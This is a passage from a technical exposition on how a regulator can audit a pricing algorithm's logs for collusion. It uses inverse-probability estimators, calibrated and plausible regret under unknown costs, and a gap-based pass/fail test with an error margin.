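The seller would have sold 0.40 on average. The plain average over the 5,500 trials is 0.56, because the good half has ten times as many trials as the bad half. Inverse weighting gives each of the 5,000 good trials a weight of 10 and each of the 500 bad trials a weight of 100, so each half counts for 50,000 rounds and the result is 0.40. A longer log would not correct the plain average, which would converge to 0.56.

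Even if demand never changes, the plain average has a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017), in *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators*, give the example of a rule that tries an option until its first failure and then abandons it. Suppose the option is a price at which half of all buyers buy. Half the time the first buyer refuses and the recorded average is zero. A quarter of the time there is one sale and then a refusal, so the average is one half, and so on. The expected average is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, although the true rate is 0.5. The average is too low because an early refusal ends the trial before later sales can offset it, whereas early sales lead to more trials, which dilute their effect. If the seller kept even a small chance of returning to the price, inverse weighting would remove the bias, because a rare return would carry a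 large weight.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of this bias for UCB1, a standard learning algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. The bias is largest when two options are equally good, and relative to the standard error it shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. If the chance of a sale is 50%, the bias is only about 0.05 standard errors after a million rounds by their formula, and halving it would take 10²⁴ rounds. Shifts in demand are a much greater danger to a pricing audit than this bias.

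Confounding occurs when prices follow changes in demand that the analyst does not see. This happened in the five-round log, where seller 1 posted its low price only on the days of its rival's sale. Günther and colleagues mention such selection effects of past pricing as one reason demand models fitted to insurance data are often biased.

Inverse weighting can correct for such hidden causes even if the regulator never learns of them. If the algorithm had data on its rival's sale, its probabilities for that day already reflect the sale, and the price is then drawn at random from those probabilities. The regulator needs the probability that the algorithm used that day and cannot substitute one calculated from frequencies. In the table above, the seller posted the price in 5.5 percent of all rounds, and dividing every sale by 0.055 gives 0.56, the same as the plain average. A manager who overrides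 the algorithm on busy days also brings back the confounding, because the recorded probabilities no longer describe how the seller chose its prices.

### How large the error is

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in the one log that the regulator has. The estimate for a round is x/π with probability π and otherwise zero, so its mean square is π(x/π)² = x²/π. Subtracting the square of its mean, x², gives the variance:

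Var[x̂ₜ(q)] = xₜ(q)² · (1/πₜ(q) − 1).

This is x² for a price that the algorithm posts half the time and 1,899x² for a price it posts once in 1,900 rounds.

That second figure is the exploration rate of the 2025 simulation, which gives about 526 trials of 0.50 in a million rounds. Suppose seller 2 stays at 0.65 and seller 1 posts 0.60 whenever it is not exploring. Seller 1's demand at 0.50 is 0.43875, so the variance per round is 366. The standard error of the average quantity is √(366/1,000,000), or 0.0191. Each unit earns 0.40 above cost, so the standard error of the estimated profit is about 0.0076.

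The regret the regulator is looking for is 0.0061. The true profit at 0.50 is 0.1755, but the estimate could easily come out anywhere between 0.160 and 0.191. That range includes the profit of about 0.169 that the seller earned when it posted 0.60, so a million rounds are not enough to tell whether it should have cut its price.

If the log records expected demand, this uncertainty comes from the number of trials, because each of the 526 trials shows the same quantity, 0.43875. Chance might have produced 503 or 549 trials, about 4.4 percent fewer or more, and estimated sales would have changed in the same proportion. That accounts for the whole error, since 4.4 percent of 0.1755 is 0.0076.

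Real logs usually contain a second source of error. If one buyer arrives in each round, the log records a sale or no sale, not the probability of a sale. Nedelec and colleagues give the general formula,

variance = x²(1/π − 1) + V/π,

where V is the variance of the outcome at a given price. For a single yes-or-no sale V is x(1 − x), and the standard error of the estimated profit rises from 0.0076 to 0.0115.

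### Ways to reduce the error

The most direct remedy is to try other prices more often. If the seller explored in 10 percent of rounds instead of 1 percent, the standard error with expected demand would fall from 0.0076 to 0.0024. But if the 19 prices run from 0.05 to 0.95, a random price earns only 0.105 on average, so exploring in 10 percent of rounds would cost the seller about 0.0064 per round. That is slightly more than it loses by posting 0.60 instead of 0.50.

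Most of this cost comes from prices that no sensible seller would consider. If seller 1 used its 1 percent of exploration only on 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the standard error would be 0.0030, and exploration would raise its profit, because all three prices earn more than 0.60. But the regulator would learn nothing about the other prices. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study this choice in general in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* and find that concentrating on actions with high rewards reduces variance but risks missing information about other actions that the rule being evaluated might take.

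The other remedies change the calculation but not the seller's prices. For three of them, the table shows the standard error of the estimated profit at a price of 0.50, calculated from the million-round log.

| Estimator | Log records expected demand | Log records single sales | Bias in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability | 0.0076 | 0.0115 | none |
| Weights clipped at 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | −0.166 |
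| Self-normalised | 0 | 0.0087 | none in this market |
| Doubly robust, demand model off by 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.0087 | none |

**Clipping** limits the weight of any single round to a maximum U:

x̂ₜ(q) = xₜ(q) · min(1/πₜ(q), U) if the seller posted q, and 0 otherwise.

The variance falls because no trial can count for more than U rounds, but clipping also introduces a bias, which is always downward. The expected value of the clipped estimate is xₜ(q) · min(1, πₜ(q)U), which is too low whenever the limit applies. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, prove this result for non-negative rewards in general.

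In the running example, a limit of 100 cuts a weight of 1,900 to 100, so the regulator would estimate the profit at a price of 0.50 as about 0.009 instead of 0.1755. In an audit this error favours the seller, because rarely tried prices have large weights and a colluding seller rarely tries the competitive price. A clipped estimate can still give a cautious lower bound on regret, but a low result is only weak evidence in the seller's favour.

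Lichtenberg and colleagues try to offset the bias by also raising very small weights to a minimum. This reduced the overall error in a simulation with eight actions and 300 rounds, although they had no rule for choosing the two limits. The method is poorly suited to a regret test because, as the limits tighten, the estimate for every alternative approaches the average reward in the log. For a pricing log, that average is what the seller actually earned, so the estimated regret moves towards zero.

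**Self-normalising** divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of rounds:

average quantity at q = Σ [xₜ(q)/πₜ(q)] / Σ [1/πₜ(q)], with both sums over the rounds in which the seller posted q.

If a price happens to be tried more often than expected, the numerator and denominator rise together. This removes the whole error in a market where each trial shows the same quantity. The ratio also gives the right answer of 0.40 in the earlier log with high and low demand, because it keeps the correct weights.

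Some error remains when demand varies. If seller 2 holds its sale on two days in five, chosen at random, and seller 1 tries 0.50 with the same small probability every day, the standard error with expected demand is 0.0014, compared with 0.0067 for the ordinary estimator. The estimate depends on which days the trials fall on, but no longer on how many there are. Dividing by a random number also introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. The formula also combines all the rounds, so the simple proof for each round no longer applies.

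Nedelec and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated task in which a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. They used 300 runs from ten successive versions of the program to estimate how well the final version would do. The typical error was 237 with plain inverse weighting, 87 with weights clipped at 10, 43 with normalised weights and 33 with both.

**Subtracting a demand model** reduces the variance without giving up unbiasedness. The regulator first predicts the quantity mₜ(q) that the seller would sell at each price, then uses the trials only to correct the prediction:

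x̂ₜ(q) = mₜ(q) + [xₜ(q) − mₜ(q)] / πₜ(q) if the seller posted q, and mₜ(q) otherwise.

On average, the correction adds xₜ(q) − mₜ(q), so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. The variance now depends on the size of the model's mistakes, because (x − m)² replaces x² in the first term of the formula above. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the probabilities or the model is correct. In an audit with verified probabilities, the model affects only the precision.

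Even a rough prediction, within 0.05 of true demand, reduces the standard error from 0.0076 to 0.0009 if the log records expected demand. That would be enough to detect a regret of 0.0061. If the log records single yes-or-no sales instead, the standard error falls only from 0.0115 to 0.0087, and a perfect model would hardly reduce it further. This is because the model can predict how many buyers will accept a price on average but not whether a particular buyer will, and only about 526 buyers in the log were offered a price of 0.50.

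Most sellers are somewhere in between. If 100 buyers arrived in each round and decided independently, the standard error with the same model would be about 0.0012. A supermarket chain that sets prices daily would therefore be much easier to audit than a seller that quotes each customer a separate price.

The regulator must fit the model for each round on earlier rounds only. If the fit included the current round's outcome, the model's prediction would partly reproduce the random variation in that outcome, and the correction would no longer be right on average. Including later rounds can bias the correction too, because the algorithm chose its later prices partly in response to the current sale. The regulator may use other information that does not depend on the current draw, such as the day of the week or a rival's price in the same round.

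Using the model without the correction would bring back the bias. Günther and colleagues show this in a simulated market for travel insurance, where an insurer randomly picks one of five adjustments to its profit margin for each customer. Their demand model leaves out the traveller's destination and some interactions between customer characteristics. Its error barely falls after about 50,000 customers, while inverse weighting keeps improving.

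They also propose borrowing information from neighbouring prices. Suppose an insurer offers three similar customers discounts of 10, 20 and 30 percent, respectively, on a price of 100, and each discount had a one-third chance of being chosen. The first and third customers buy, paying 90 and 70, and the second refuses. Plain inverse weighting estimates revenue per customer at 90, 0 and 70 for the three discounts, and the 0 is absurd. If the insurer assumes that expected revenue changes linearly with the discount, the estimates become about 63, 53 and 43.

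In the larger simulation, this smoothing with an assumed quadratic curve was as accurate as plain inverse weighting with twice as many customers. The same gain in the running example would reduce the standard error from 0.0076 to about 0.0054. The estimate remains unbiased only if the assumed curve is right, and in the simulation it was nearly right by design.

### Methods that need stable demand

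Many off-policy evaluation methods reduce the error further by assuming that the environment stays the same while the decision rule changes. This assumption often fails for pricing logs because rivals change their prices too.

Agarwal and colleagues study logs collected by several successive systems. They divide each outcome by the average probability across all the systems, rather than the probability under the system that produced it. They prove that this never increases the variance, and in the pole-balancing experiment it reduced the error from 237 to 25. But their proof assumes that every system faced the same mix of circumstances. In the log with high and low demand, the average probability is 0.055, and dividing by it gives 0.56, which is wrong.

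They also give an example with two logged observations, in which discarding the one from the less suitable system reduces the variance from 64.27 to 4.27. A regulator cannot discard the rounds that raise the variance, because regret is an average over all rounds. If the seller rarely tried 0.50 while demand was low, those few trials are the only evidence of sales at that price for half the log.

In *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing*, Elmachtoub, Gupta and Zhao (2023) designed a pricing-specific estimator that does not use posting probabilities. It is meant for firms that hardly randomise their prices, for which inverse weights are enormous or undefined. The estimator starts from a demand model and corrects it with a weighted average of the logged sales. They choose the weights that minimise the largest possible mean squared error over all revenue functions that are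 reasonably smooth and stay between zero and the price.

They tested it on car loan applications from a North American lender, treating the interest rate as the price. Nobody knows how the applicants would have responded to other rates, so they fitted a machine-learning model to the full data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew samples of 50 applications and estimated the revenue from raising or lowering every rate. These are the mean squared errors for one group of 1,065 loans:

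| Change in rates | Balanced | Regression alone | Doubly robust, linear demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 5% lower | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5% higher | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 10% higher | 0.37 | 0.44 | 1.23 |

The balanced estimator has the lowest error of the three in every row, though an earlier version of the method did slightly better for the 10 percent cut. In a second group of 578 loans, the results were mixed. For a 5 percent increase, the balanced estimator had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.45 for the regression. It was slightly worse than the regression for a 10 percent cut, and the doubly robust method was best for a 5 percent cut. Elmachtoub and colleagues did not include plain inverse weighting in the comparison.

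For a lender that records what it knows about each applicant, the balanced estimator is a sensible way to get more out of a small sample. An auditor who used it would have to assume that demand depends only on the price and the characteristics in the log. If the seller raised its price whenever a rival did and the log omits the rival's prices, inverse weighting could correct for this using the recorded probabilities, but the balanced estimator could not.

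Recent work on learning algorithms has concentrated on confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value in, say, 95 percent of cases. The usual interval, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, relies on the estimate following a bell curve. If an algorithm keeps changing its probabilities, the estimate may not follow one, even when it is unbiased. According to *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), LinUCB, a widely used algorithm, may never settle down if its model of rewards is wrong, which can make intervals calculated from its data invalid.

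A common solution is to give less weight to rounds with very small probabilities. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists such estimators among the main approaches. They work well when the quantity of interest is the same in every round, but when demand varies, the new weights also change what the regulator is estimating. In the log with high and low demand, averaging the rounds' estimates with weights proportional to the square root of each round's posting probability gives about 0.50 instead of 0.40.

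*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) estimates how much better a learned decision rule would do than a fixed baseline, which is close to the regulator's question. The method learns a rule from the data up to a given point, tests it on the next observation by inverse weighting, and repeats this through the log. Since no observation helps choose the rule it tests, the same lucky sale cannot both lead the method to pick a price and inflate the estimate for that pick. In experiments, the intervals typically contained the true value as often as intended and were narrower than those of competing methods, even though the algorithm explored less and less. But a rule learned from past rounds is a good guide to the best alternative only if later rounds resemble them.

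*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids inverse weights by fitting a simulator of the environment to the logged data and running the algorithm in it. Its intervals allow for the uncertainty in the simulator, and they kept the intended coverage in settings where standard off-policy methods failed. The method can also estimate an algorithm's average reward over many possible runs, which can't be estimated from a pricing log alone, as the example of the coin-flipping program showed. The simulator makes this possible by adding assumptions about the environment and letting the algorithm be restarted. For a pricing audit, the simulator would have to reproduce how buyers and rivals behave, and the seller could dispute every part of it.

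## Turning sales estimates into a regret estimate when costs are unknown

The inverse-probability estimator gives the regulator an estimated quantity for every price in every round. To calculate calibrated regret from these quantities, the regulator must find the best price remapping and assume a cost. Both steps are easy to compute, but each introduces a bias, and a wrong cost can make a colluding seller look competitive.

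### Comparing prices in pairs

A remapping assigns a replacement to every price, so 19 prices allow 19¹⁹ remappings, or about 2 × 10²⁴. Nobody has to search through them. As Hartline and colleagues point out, replacing 0.60 has no effect on what the seller earns in the rounds in which it posted 0.45. The regulator can therefore look for the best replacement for each price separately. For a price p and an alternative q, the estimated gain at cost c is

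G(p, q) = (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c) x̂ₜ(q) − (p − c) x̂ₜ(p)].

For each p, the regulator takes the q with the largest gain, then adds up these gains over all p:

estimated regret at cost c = Σₚ max over q of G(p, q).

With 19 prices, this takes only 361 comparisons.

In the million-round log, seller 2 stays at 0.65 and seller 1, whose cost is 0.1, posts 0.60 except when it explores. The regulator wants to know what seller 1 would have gained by replacing 0.60 with 0.50. In a round in which seller 1 posted 0.60, the estimated quantity at 0.50 is zero. The formula both multiplies and divides by the probability of posting 0.60, so that probability cancels and the round counts as a loss of the 0.169 that seller 1 earned. In a round in which seller 1 posted 0.50, it sold 0.439, which the estimator multiplies by 1,900. Multiplying the result by the margin of 0.40 and the 99 percent probability of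 posting 0.60 shows that the round adds about 330.

The log should contain about 526 rounds at 0.50 and 990,500 at 0.60. The gains add up to about 173,800 and the losses to about 167,800, which leaves a net gain of 0.006 per round. Because this is a small difference between two large sums, the estimated gain would have been zero if the algorithm had happened to draw 0.50 only 508 times.

The five-round log illustrates the sum over prices. With the true quantities, replacing 0.60 with 0.50 gains 0.0061 on each of the three ordinary days, and replacing 0.45 with any other price gains nothing on the two sale days. The average gain over the five rounds is 0.0037, the calibrated regret found earlier.

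### Choosing the cost

When a regulator knows only that a seller's cost lies within a range, Hartline and colleagues calculate regret at every cost in the range and use the lowest value, which they call plausible regret. This gives the seller the benefit of the doubt, because it fails only if no cost in the range would make its prices competitive. They compare this approach with the reluctance of American courts to rule on what a firm was thinking.

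There are infinitely many costs in the range, but the calculation is still short. The cost only multiplies the change in quantity, so the gain from switching between any two prices is a straight line when plotted against cost. These are the lines for a seller that posts 0.60 against a rival at 0.65, ignoring exploration:

| Replacement for 0.60 | Change in revenue | Change in quantity | Gain at cost 0.1 | Gain at cost 0.2 | Gain at cost 0.3 | Gain at cost 0.4 |
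|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.0161 | +0.10 | 0.0061 | −0.0039 | −0.0139 | −0.0239 |
| 0.55 | +0.0106 | +0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.0006 | −0.0044 | −0.0094 |
| 0.60 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | −0.0156 | −0.05 | −0.0106 | −0.0056 | −0.0006 | 0.0044 |
| Regret (largest gain) | | | 0.0061 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.0044 |

The extra sales from a lower price are worth less when each unit costs more to supply, so regret falls to zero as the assumed cost rises. It stays at zero over a range of costs, then rises again when the cost is so high that the seller should have charged more than 0.60.

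At each point, the regret curve equals the highest of several straight lines, so it consists of straight pieces and is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. The sum of these curves over all the prices the seller used has the same properties. Once a convex curve starts to rise, it never falls again, so any local minimum the regulator finds is also the lowest point overall. That point is either at an end of the allowed range or at a corner where two lines cross. With 19 prices there are at most 342 corners.

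The same cost has to account for every price in the log, which limits how much this leniency can lower the regret estimate. In the five-round log, a cost of 0.25 would justify posting 0.60 on ordinary days. But at that cost, the 0.45 posted on sale days would be too low, since 0.55 would have earned 0.0076 more per round. The most favourable single cost is about 0.195, which gives a total regret of 0.0018, half the true figure. A seller that varies its prices is harder to excuse in this way than one that posts the same price every day.

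### The rationalizable set

The idea of solving for an unknown cost and an unknown regret together comes from the study of auctions. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) set out to estimate how much advertisers on Microsoft's search engine valued a click. Economists usually infer such values by assuming that bidders have reached an equilibrium, but Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that each advertiser had learned to bid well enough to have low best-in-hindsight regret.

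They knew the auction rules and everyone's bids, so they could calculate how many clicks any other bid would have won and what it would have cost. An advertiser who values a click at v and has a regret of at most r must satisfy, for every alternative bid,

v × (extra clicks) − (extra payment) ≤ r.

On a graph with v on one axis and r on the other, each alternative bid rules out everything on one side of a straight line. The remaining pairs of v and r form the rationalizable set, which is convex. Its lower edge shows the least regret the advertiser can have at each value. Hartline suggests estimating the value from the lowest point of the set. In the Microsoft data, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers typically bid well below what a click was worth to them, often by as much as 40 percent.

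A seller's cost plays the same role as an advertiser's value, so Hartline and colleagues could adapt the method to pricing. They replaced best-in-hindsight regret with calibrated regret, which shrinks the set because calibrated regret is never lower than best-in-hindsight regret. They also used estimated sales at other prices in place of the known outcomes of other bids. As Hartline notes, the set is exact for the rounds in the data when those outcomes are known; its edges are only estimates when it is computed from a pricing log.

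A regulator also has a different purpose from Nekipelov and colleagues, who assumed that regret was low in order to learn the value. The regulator is trying to find out whether regret is low, so it can't assume this. In an audit, the cost with the lowest regret is therefore the assumption most favourable to the seller, and may be a poor estimate of its true cost.

Such an estimate can be poor, as the laboratory experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) shows. In the experiment, 120 people bid in groups of five, in sessions of 1,500 simulated ad auctions. Each player was randomly assigned a value per click, so the true values were known. Estimating each player's value as the one that gave the lowest regret was at least as accurate as the standard methods, which assume equilibrium. But all the methods had large errors for players with low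 values, who tended to overbid. Players with the lowest value lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, compared with less than 6 percent for those with the highest. The errors arise because someone who overbids looks like a competent bidder with a higher value. A seller that charges too much can likewise be mistaken for a competent seller with a higher cost.

However, *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applied this method to advertising on the property website Zillow and found that many bidders had high regret even at the value most favourable to them. For bidders who had spent their whole budget, the data gave no upper limit on the value. Similarly, if a seller in a pricing log always posts the highest price on the grid, any sufficiently high cost will justify that price, so the only upper limit on cost is the one the regulator sets.

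### Bias from choosing the best price and the best cost

The estimated quantities are right on average, and so is the estimated gain for any given pair of prices at a given cost. The estimated regret is not right on average, because the regulator picks the replacement price with the largest estimated gain, and a price can have the largest estimate partly by luck.

Suppose two alternatives are equally good and their estimated profits have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.0076, as in the million-round log. The higher estimate will exceed the true profit by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 0.0043, which is 70 percent of the regret the regulator is trying to detect. With five equally good alternatives, the average excess would be 0.0088.

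In the running example, several of the alternatives are almost equally good. If seller 1 posts 0.60, its true regret is 0.0061, but the same kind of calculation gives an average estimate of about 0.0113. A seller that posts 0.50, the best price on the grid, would appear to have a regret of about 0.0042 when it has none. The estimated gain from keeping the same price is always zero, so errors in the other estimates can push the maximum above zero but never below it.

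This bias shrinks with the standard error, so the best remedy is to estimate sales more precisely. Subtracting a rough demand model cut the standard error to 0.0009 when the log recorded expected demand. The bias from choosing between two equally good prices would then be 0.0005.

Minimising over cost introduces a bias in the opposite direction, because the regulator picks the cost at which the errors favour the seller. If the estimated quantity at 0.50 is one standard error too high, the gain from switching to 0.50 appears to be 0.0138 instead of 0.0061 at the true cost of 0.1, but it disappears at an assumed cost of 0.22. Errors in estimated profit are also proportional to the margin, so they shrink as the assumed cost rises.

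This downward bias adds to the leniency that Hartline and colleagues intended, since plausible regret can be lower than true regret even when every quantity is known exactly. Which bias is larger, upward or downward, depends on how wide the range of costs is. If the regulator knows the cost, only the upward bias remains.

Splitting the sample removes the upward bias. The regulator chooses the best remapping using one part of the log and measures its gain on another, so the luck that influenced the choice doesn't affect the measurement. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates with and without splitting on simulated auction bids, sorted into bins with a separate replacement for each bin. As the number of bins increased from 20 to 320, estimated regret rose from 0.0022 to 0.0036 when the same rounds were used for choosing and measuring, but fell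 from 0.0021 to 0.0016 when separate halves were used.

The second set of figures falls because more bins leave fewer rounds in each, so the method chooses worse replacements. The remapping it chooses can't do better than the best one, so a split sample underestimates regret on average. In the running example, the average estimate would be about 0.0039. A high split-sample estimate is therefore strong evidence against a seller, while a low one is weak evidence in its favour.

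Splitting also leaves only about 263 trials of 0.50 in each half of the million-round log, which raises the standard error from 0.0076 to 0.0108. Cross-fitting recovers most of the lost precision by repeating the procedure with the halves exchanged and averaging the results, but each choice of remapping still uses only half the log.

Learning algorithms also complicate cross-fitting, because the prices drawn in the first half of the log affect the algorithm's probabilities in the second. If the regulator chooses a remapping from the second half and measures it on the first, the choice may depend on the draws it is supposed to be independent of. The regulator can avoid this by always choosing from earlier rounds and measuring on later ones, but the remapping may be out of date if demand has changed in the meantime.

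Hartline and colleagues add an error margin to the estimate before reaching a verdict, rather than splitting the log. They make the margin large enough to cover every pair of prices at once. It also has to cover every cost in the range, which is easy because the error for any pair of prices is a straight line in the cost. If the error is small at both ends of the range, it is small everywhere in between.

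### A simulated seller that passes at the wrong cost

Hartline and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary learning algorithm, told its true cost, could settle on high prices that would look competitive for a seller with a higher cost. They tested this on their million-round simulation of the two-seller market, where the sellers usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65.

Both sellers used a simple form of Q-learning that keeps one score for each price and no record of what the rival charged. Each update moves a score 5 percent of the way towards the latest profit plus 0.99 times the highest current score. Unless it is exploring, the program posts the price with the highest score. The scores start out high, which encourages the program to try every price early on.

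This kind of program can't learn to threaten its rival, because it doesn't store the rival's prices. Hartline and colleagues attribute the high prices to errors in the scores. Q-learning assumes a stable environment, but here the rival is learning too.

Hartline and colleagues then audited seller 1 at a range of assumed costs. At its true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, the regulator would flag the seller if it knew the true cost and clear it if costs as high as 0.3 were allowed. (A figure caption gives the threshold as 0.06, which would clear the seller even at its true cost, so the 0.006 in the text must be the intended figure.)

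The two-seller example explains this result. Against a rival at 0.65, 0.60 is the best price on the grid for any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31. At lower costs 0.55 would earn more, and at higher costs 0.65 would. Seller 1 had a cost of 0.1 but priced exactly as a competitive seller with a cost of 0.25 would have, so its prices and sales alone cannot show which kind of seller it is.

Neither the rival's prices nor a longer log would help the regulator. When Hartline and colleagues calculated the true regret using the rival's actual prices, it was similarly low at an assumed cost of 0.25. As they lengthened the simulation, regret at that cost tended to zero, apart from losses due to exploration, while regret at the true cost did not. A longer log would therefore only make the regulator more confident in clearing the seller.

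Much of the 0.012 estimate probably comes from the bias from choosing the best price. If seller 1 had posted 0.60 whenever it wasn't exploring, its true regret at a cost of 0.1 would have been about 0.0068, including 0.0007 lost to exploration. Adding the expected bias gives an average estimate of about 0.012. The same calculation at an assumed cost of 0.3 gives about 0.003. Both figures match the reported ones, although the calculation ignores the simulated sellers' learning phase. If the match is not a coincidence, over 40 percent of the estimated regret at the true cost came from sampling error.

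### Narrowing the range of costs

Hartline and colleagues recommend that the regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the market. American antitrust law distinguishes per se rules, which forbid a practice without inquiry into its effects, from the rule of reason, under which a court examines the circumstances. Hartline and colleagues designed the audit as a per se rule but would use the rule of reason to narrow the range of costs.

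The range of allowed costs has to be quite narrow. If seller 1 posts a price of 0.60 against 0.65 and the regulator allows costs up to 0.15, the seller's plausible regret is 0.0031, half its true regret. If the regulator allows costs up to 0.20, plausible regret falls to 0.0006. A regulator that overestimates the highest reasonable cost by 0.1 therefore loses nearly all the evidence against the seller.

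Pricing software often requires the seller to enter its cost, and Hartline and colleagues suggest that the law could require third-party software to log it. Their 2024 paper made a similar suggestion for platforms such as Airbnb and eBay, where sellers could be required to price competitively given the costs they report. Logging costs would have worked in the simulation because both programs used the true costs. The log would have recorded a cost of 0.1, so the regulator would not have needed to consider 0.3.

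A logged cost is less useful if the seller enters a false one. A seller with a cost of 0.1 could enter 0.25, and a perfectly competitive algorithm would then post 0.60 against a rival at 0.65. Hartline and colleagues do not count this as algorithmic collusion, because the high price comes from the seller's false input rather than the algorithm's behavior. Even so, the regulator could check the logged cost against the seller's accounts.

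Recording sellers' costs in the log would also help honest sellers whose costs change. The audit assumes one fixed cost for the whole log, which is unrealistic for a petrol station whose wholesale price changes every day. Suppose a seller's cost is 0.1 on half the days and 0.3 on the other half. Against a rival at 0.65, its best price is 0.50 on the low-cost days and 0.60 on the high-cost days, and it posts those prices. If the regulator assumes a single cost, the lowest regret it can find is 0.0025, because any cost that justifies one price makes the other look wrong. If the log included each day's cost, the regulator could value each day's sales correctly and would find no regret.

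## Passing or failing a seller on a finite log

No log can show whether a seller's regret will vanish, because the first T rounds have no effect on the limit, however large T is. Whether a seller colludes or competes for the first million rounds, its regret will vanish if it prices competitively in every later round and won't if it colludes in every later round.

Good learning algorithms have guarantees for finite play. Hartline gives one for exponential weights, a standard algorithm that keeps raising the probability of the options that have earned most. If the algorithm sees what every option would have earned, its expected best-in-hindsight regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where k is the number of options and h is the largest possible payoff. With 19 prices and payoffs of at most 1, this bound falls below 0.006 after about 330,000 rounds. A seller that sees only its own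 sales and must keep its calibrated regret low will need more rounds, but it can still reach that level. A regulator can therefore fairly set a target regret level r and check whether the seller's average regret over the recorded rounds is at most r.

### A test with a gap in the middle

A log of reasonable length can't reliably show whether a seller's regret is above or below r when the two are very close. If r is 0.006, such a log can't distinguish a regret of 0.00599 from one of 0.00601, so whether the seller passes would depend on sampling error.

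Property testing, a branch of computer science, deals with such problems by leaving a gap. A property tester must accept anything that has the property and reject anything that is far from having it, and it may answer either way in between. Hartline and colleagues apply this to pricing logs with a gap between r and 2r. For a chosen error probability α, their test makes two promises:

- A seller whose true calibrated regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, provided its algorithm gave every price enough probability in every round.
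- A seller whose plausible regret is at least 2r fails with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee that a seller passes depends on its regret at its true cost. The guarantee that a seller fails depends on its regret at whichever allowed cost is most favourable to it, so the test isn't guaranteed to fail a seller whose prices would be justified at some allowed cost.

The regulator has to account for the gap when choosing r. In the two-seller market, a seller that posts 0.60 against 0.65 and explores in 1 percent of rounds has a regret of about 0.0068 at its true cost. With r at 0.006, failure is guaranteed only for sellers with a regret of 0.012 or more, so this seller could pass. To be sure of failing it, the regulator would have to set r at 0.0034 or less.

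But r cannot be too low, because honest sellers have some regret too. Exploration alone gives a competitive seller a regret of 0.0007 in this market. Xu and colleagues point to a less obvious source in auctions, where honest bids vary for reasons an auditor cannot reconstruct, and this variation counts as calibrated regret. In their simulations, bidders who secretly coordinated the variation had no more regret than honest bidders, so any r high enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the colluding ones.

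### The rule and the burden of proof

The regulator calculates the estimated plausible regret, adds an error margin δ, and passes the seller if

estimated plausible regret + δ ≤ 2r.

Hartline and colleagues set the margin at

δ = (k p̄ / T) √[ 2 ln(2k²/α) · Σₜ (1/mₜ + 1)² ],

where k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, and mₜ is the smallest probability that the algorithm gave to any price in round t. If this smallest probability is the same number π in every round, the formula becomes

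δ = k p̄ (1/π + 1) √[ 2 ln(2k²/α) / T ].

The margin shrinks as the log gets longer and grows as exploration gets rarer. The regulator adds it to the estimate, so even a perfectly competitive seller will fail if its log is short or it hardly ever tried other prices.

The test is guaranteed to fail bad sellers at any log length, because the margin widens on a short log to cover the larger error. Only the guarantee that good sellers pass requires a minimum number of rounds. The sample-size theorem therefore gives the amount of data a good seller must supply for that guarantee to hold.

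A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by failing a seller only if the estimate minus the margin exceeds r. Every seller whose log has too little data would then pass, and a colluding seller could avoid failing by exploring as little as possible. Hartline and colleagues prevent this by requiring the seller to produce the evidence. They consider this fair because any good algorithm can be modified to collect the necessary data at a small cost. That cost depends on how much data the test needs.

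### Verdicts and estimates need similar data

A yes-or-no verdict does not need much less data than a numerical estimate of regret. Hartline and colleagues prove this in a lemma in the 2025 follow-up by showing how to turn a reliable test into a reliable estimator.

The test returns "smaller" if regret is at most some threshold, and "greater" if regret exceeds the threshold by at least ε. When we run it on the same log at thresholds ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on up to p̄, the highest possible regret, the results change from "greater" to "smaller" near the true regret.

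For example, suppose the true regret is 0.0061 and ε is 0.001. If every test's guarantee holds, the tests at thresholds up to 0.005 return "greater" and those at thresholds from 0.007 upwards return "smaller". The test at 0.006 may return either answer, because the true regret lies in its gap. The procedure then estimates regret at 0.006 or 0.007, depending on that answer, and both estimates are within 0.001 of the true value.

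The procedure runs p̄/ε tests, so the probability of at least one error is at most p̄/ε times the error probability of a single test. Here there are 950 tests, so keeping the overall error probability to 5 percent requires an error probability of about 0.00005 per test. The margin depends on the error probability only through a logarithm, so with the margin above, the pricing log would need to be about 72 percent longer.

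A test that worked with very little data would therefore yield an estimator that did too. A better test requires a better way to estimate regret or a tighter bound on the error of the existing estimate.

### Why the margin covers the error

The proof starts with one pair of prices, p and q, and one assumed cost c. In each round, the estimated gain from replacing p by q differs from the true gain by

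Dₜ = πₜ(p) · { (q − c) [x̂ₜ(q) − xₜ(q)] − (p − c) [x̂ₜ(p) − xₜ(p)] }.

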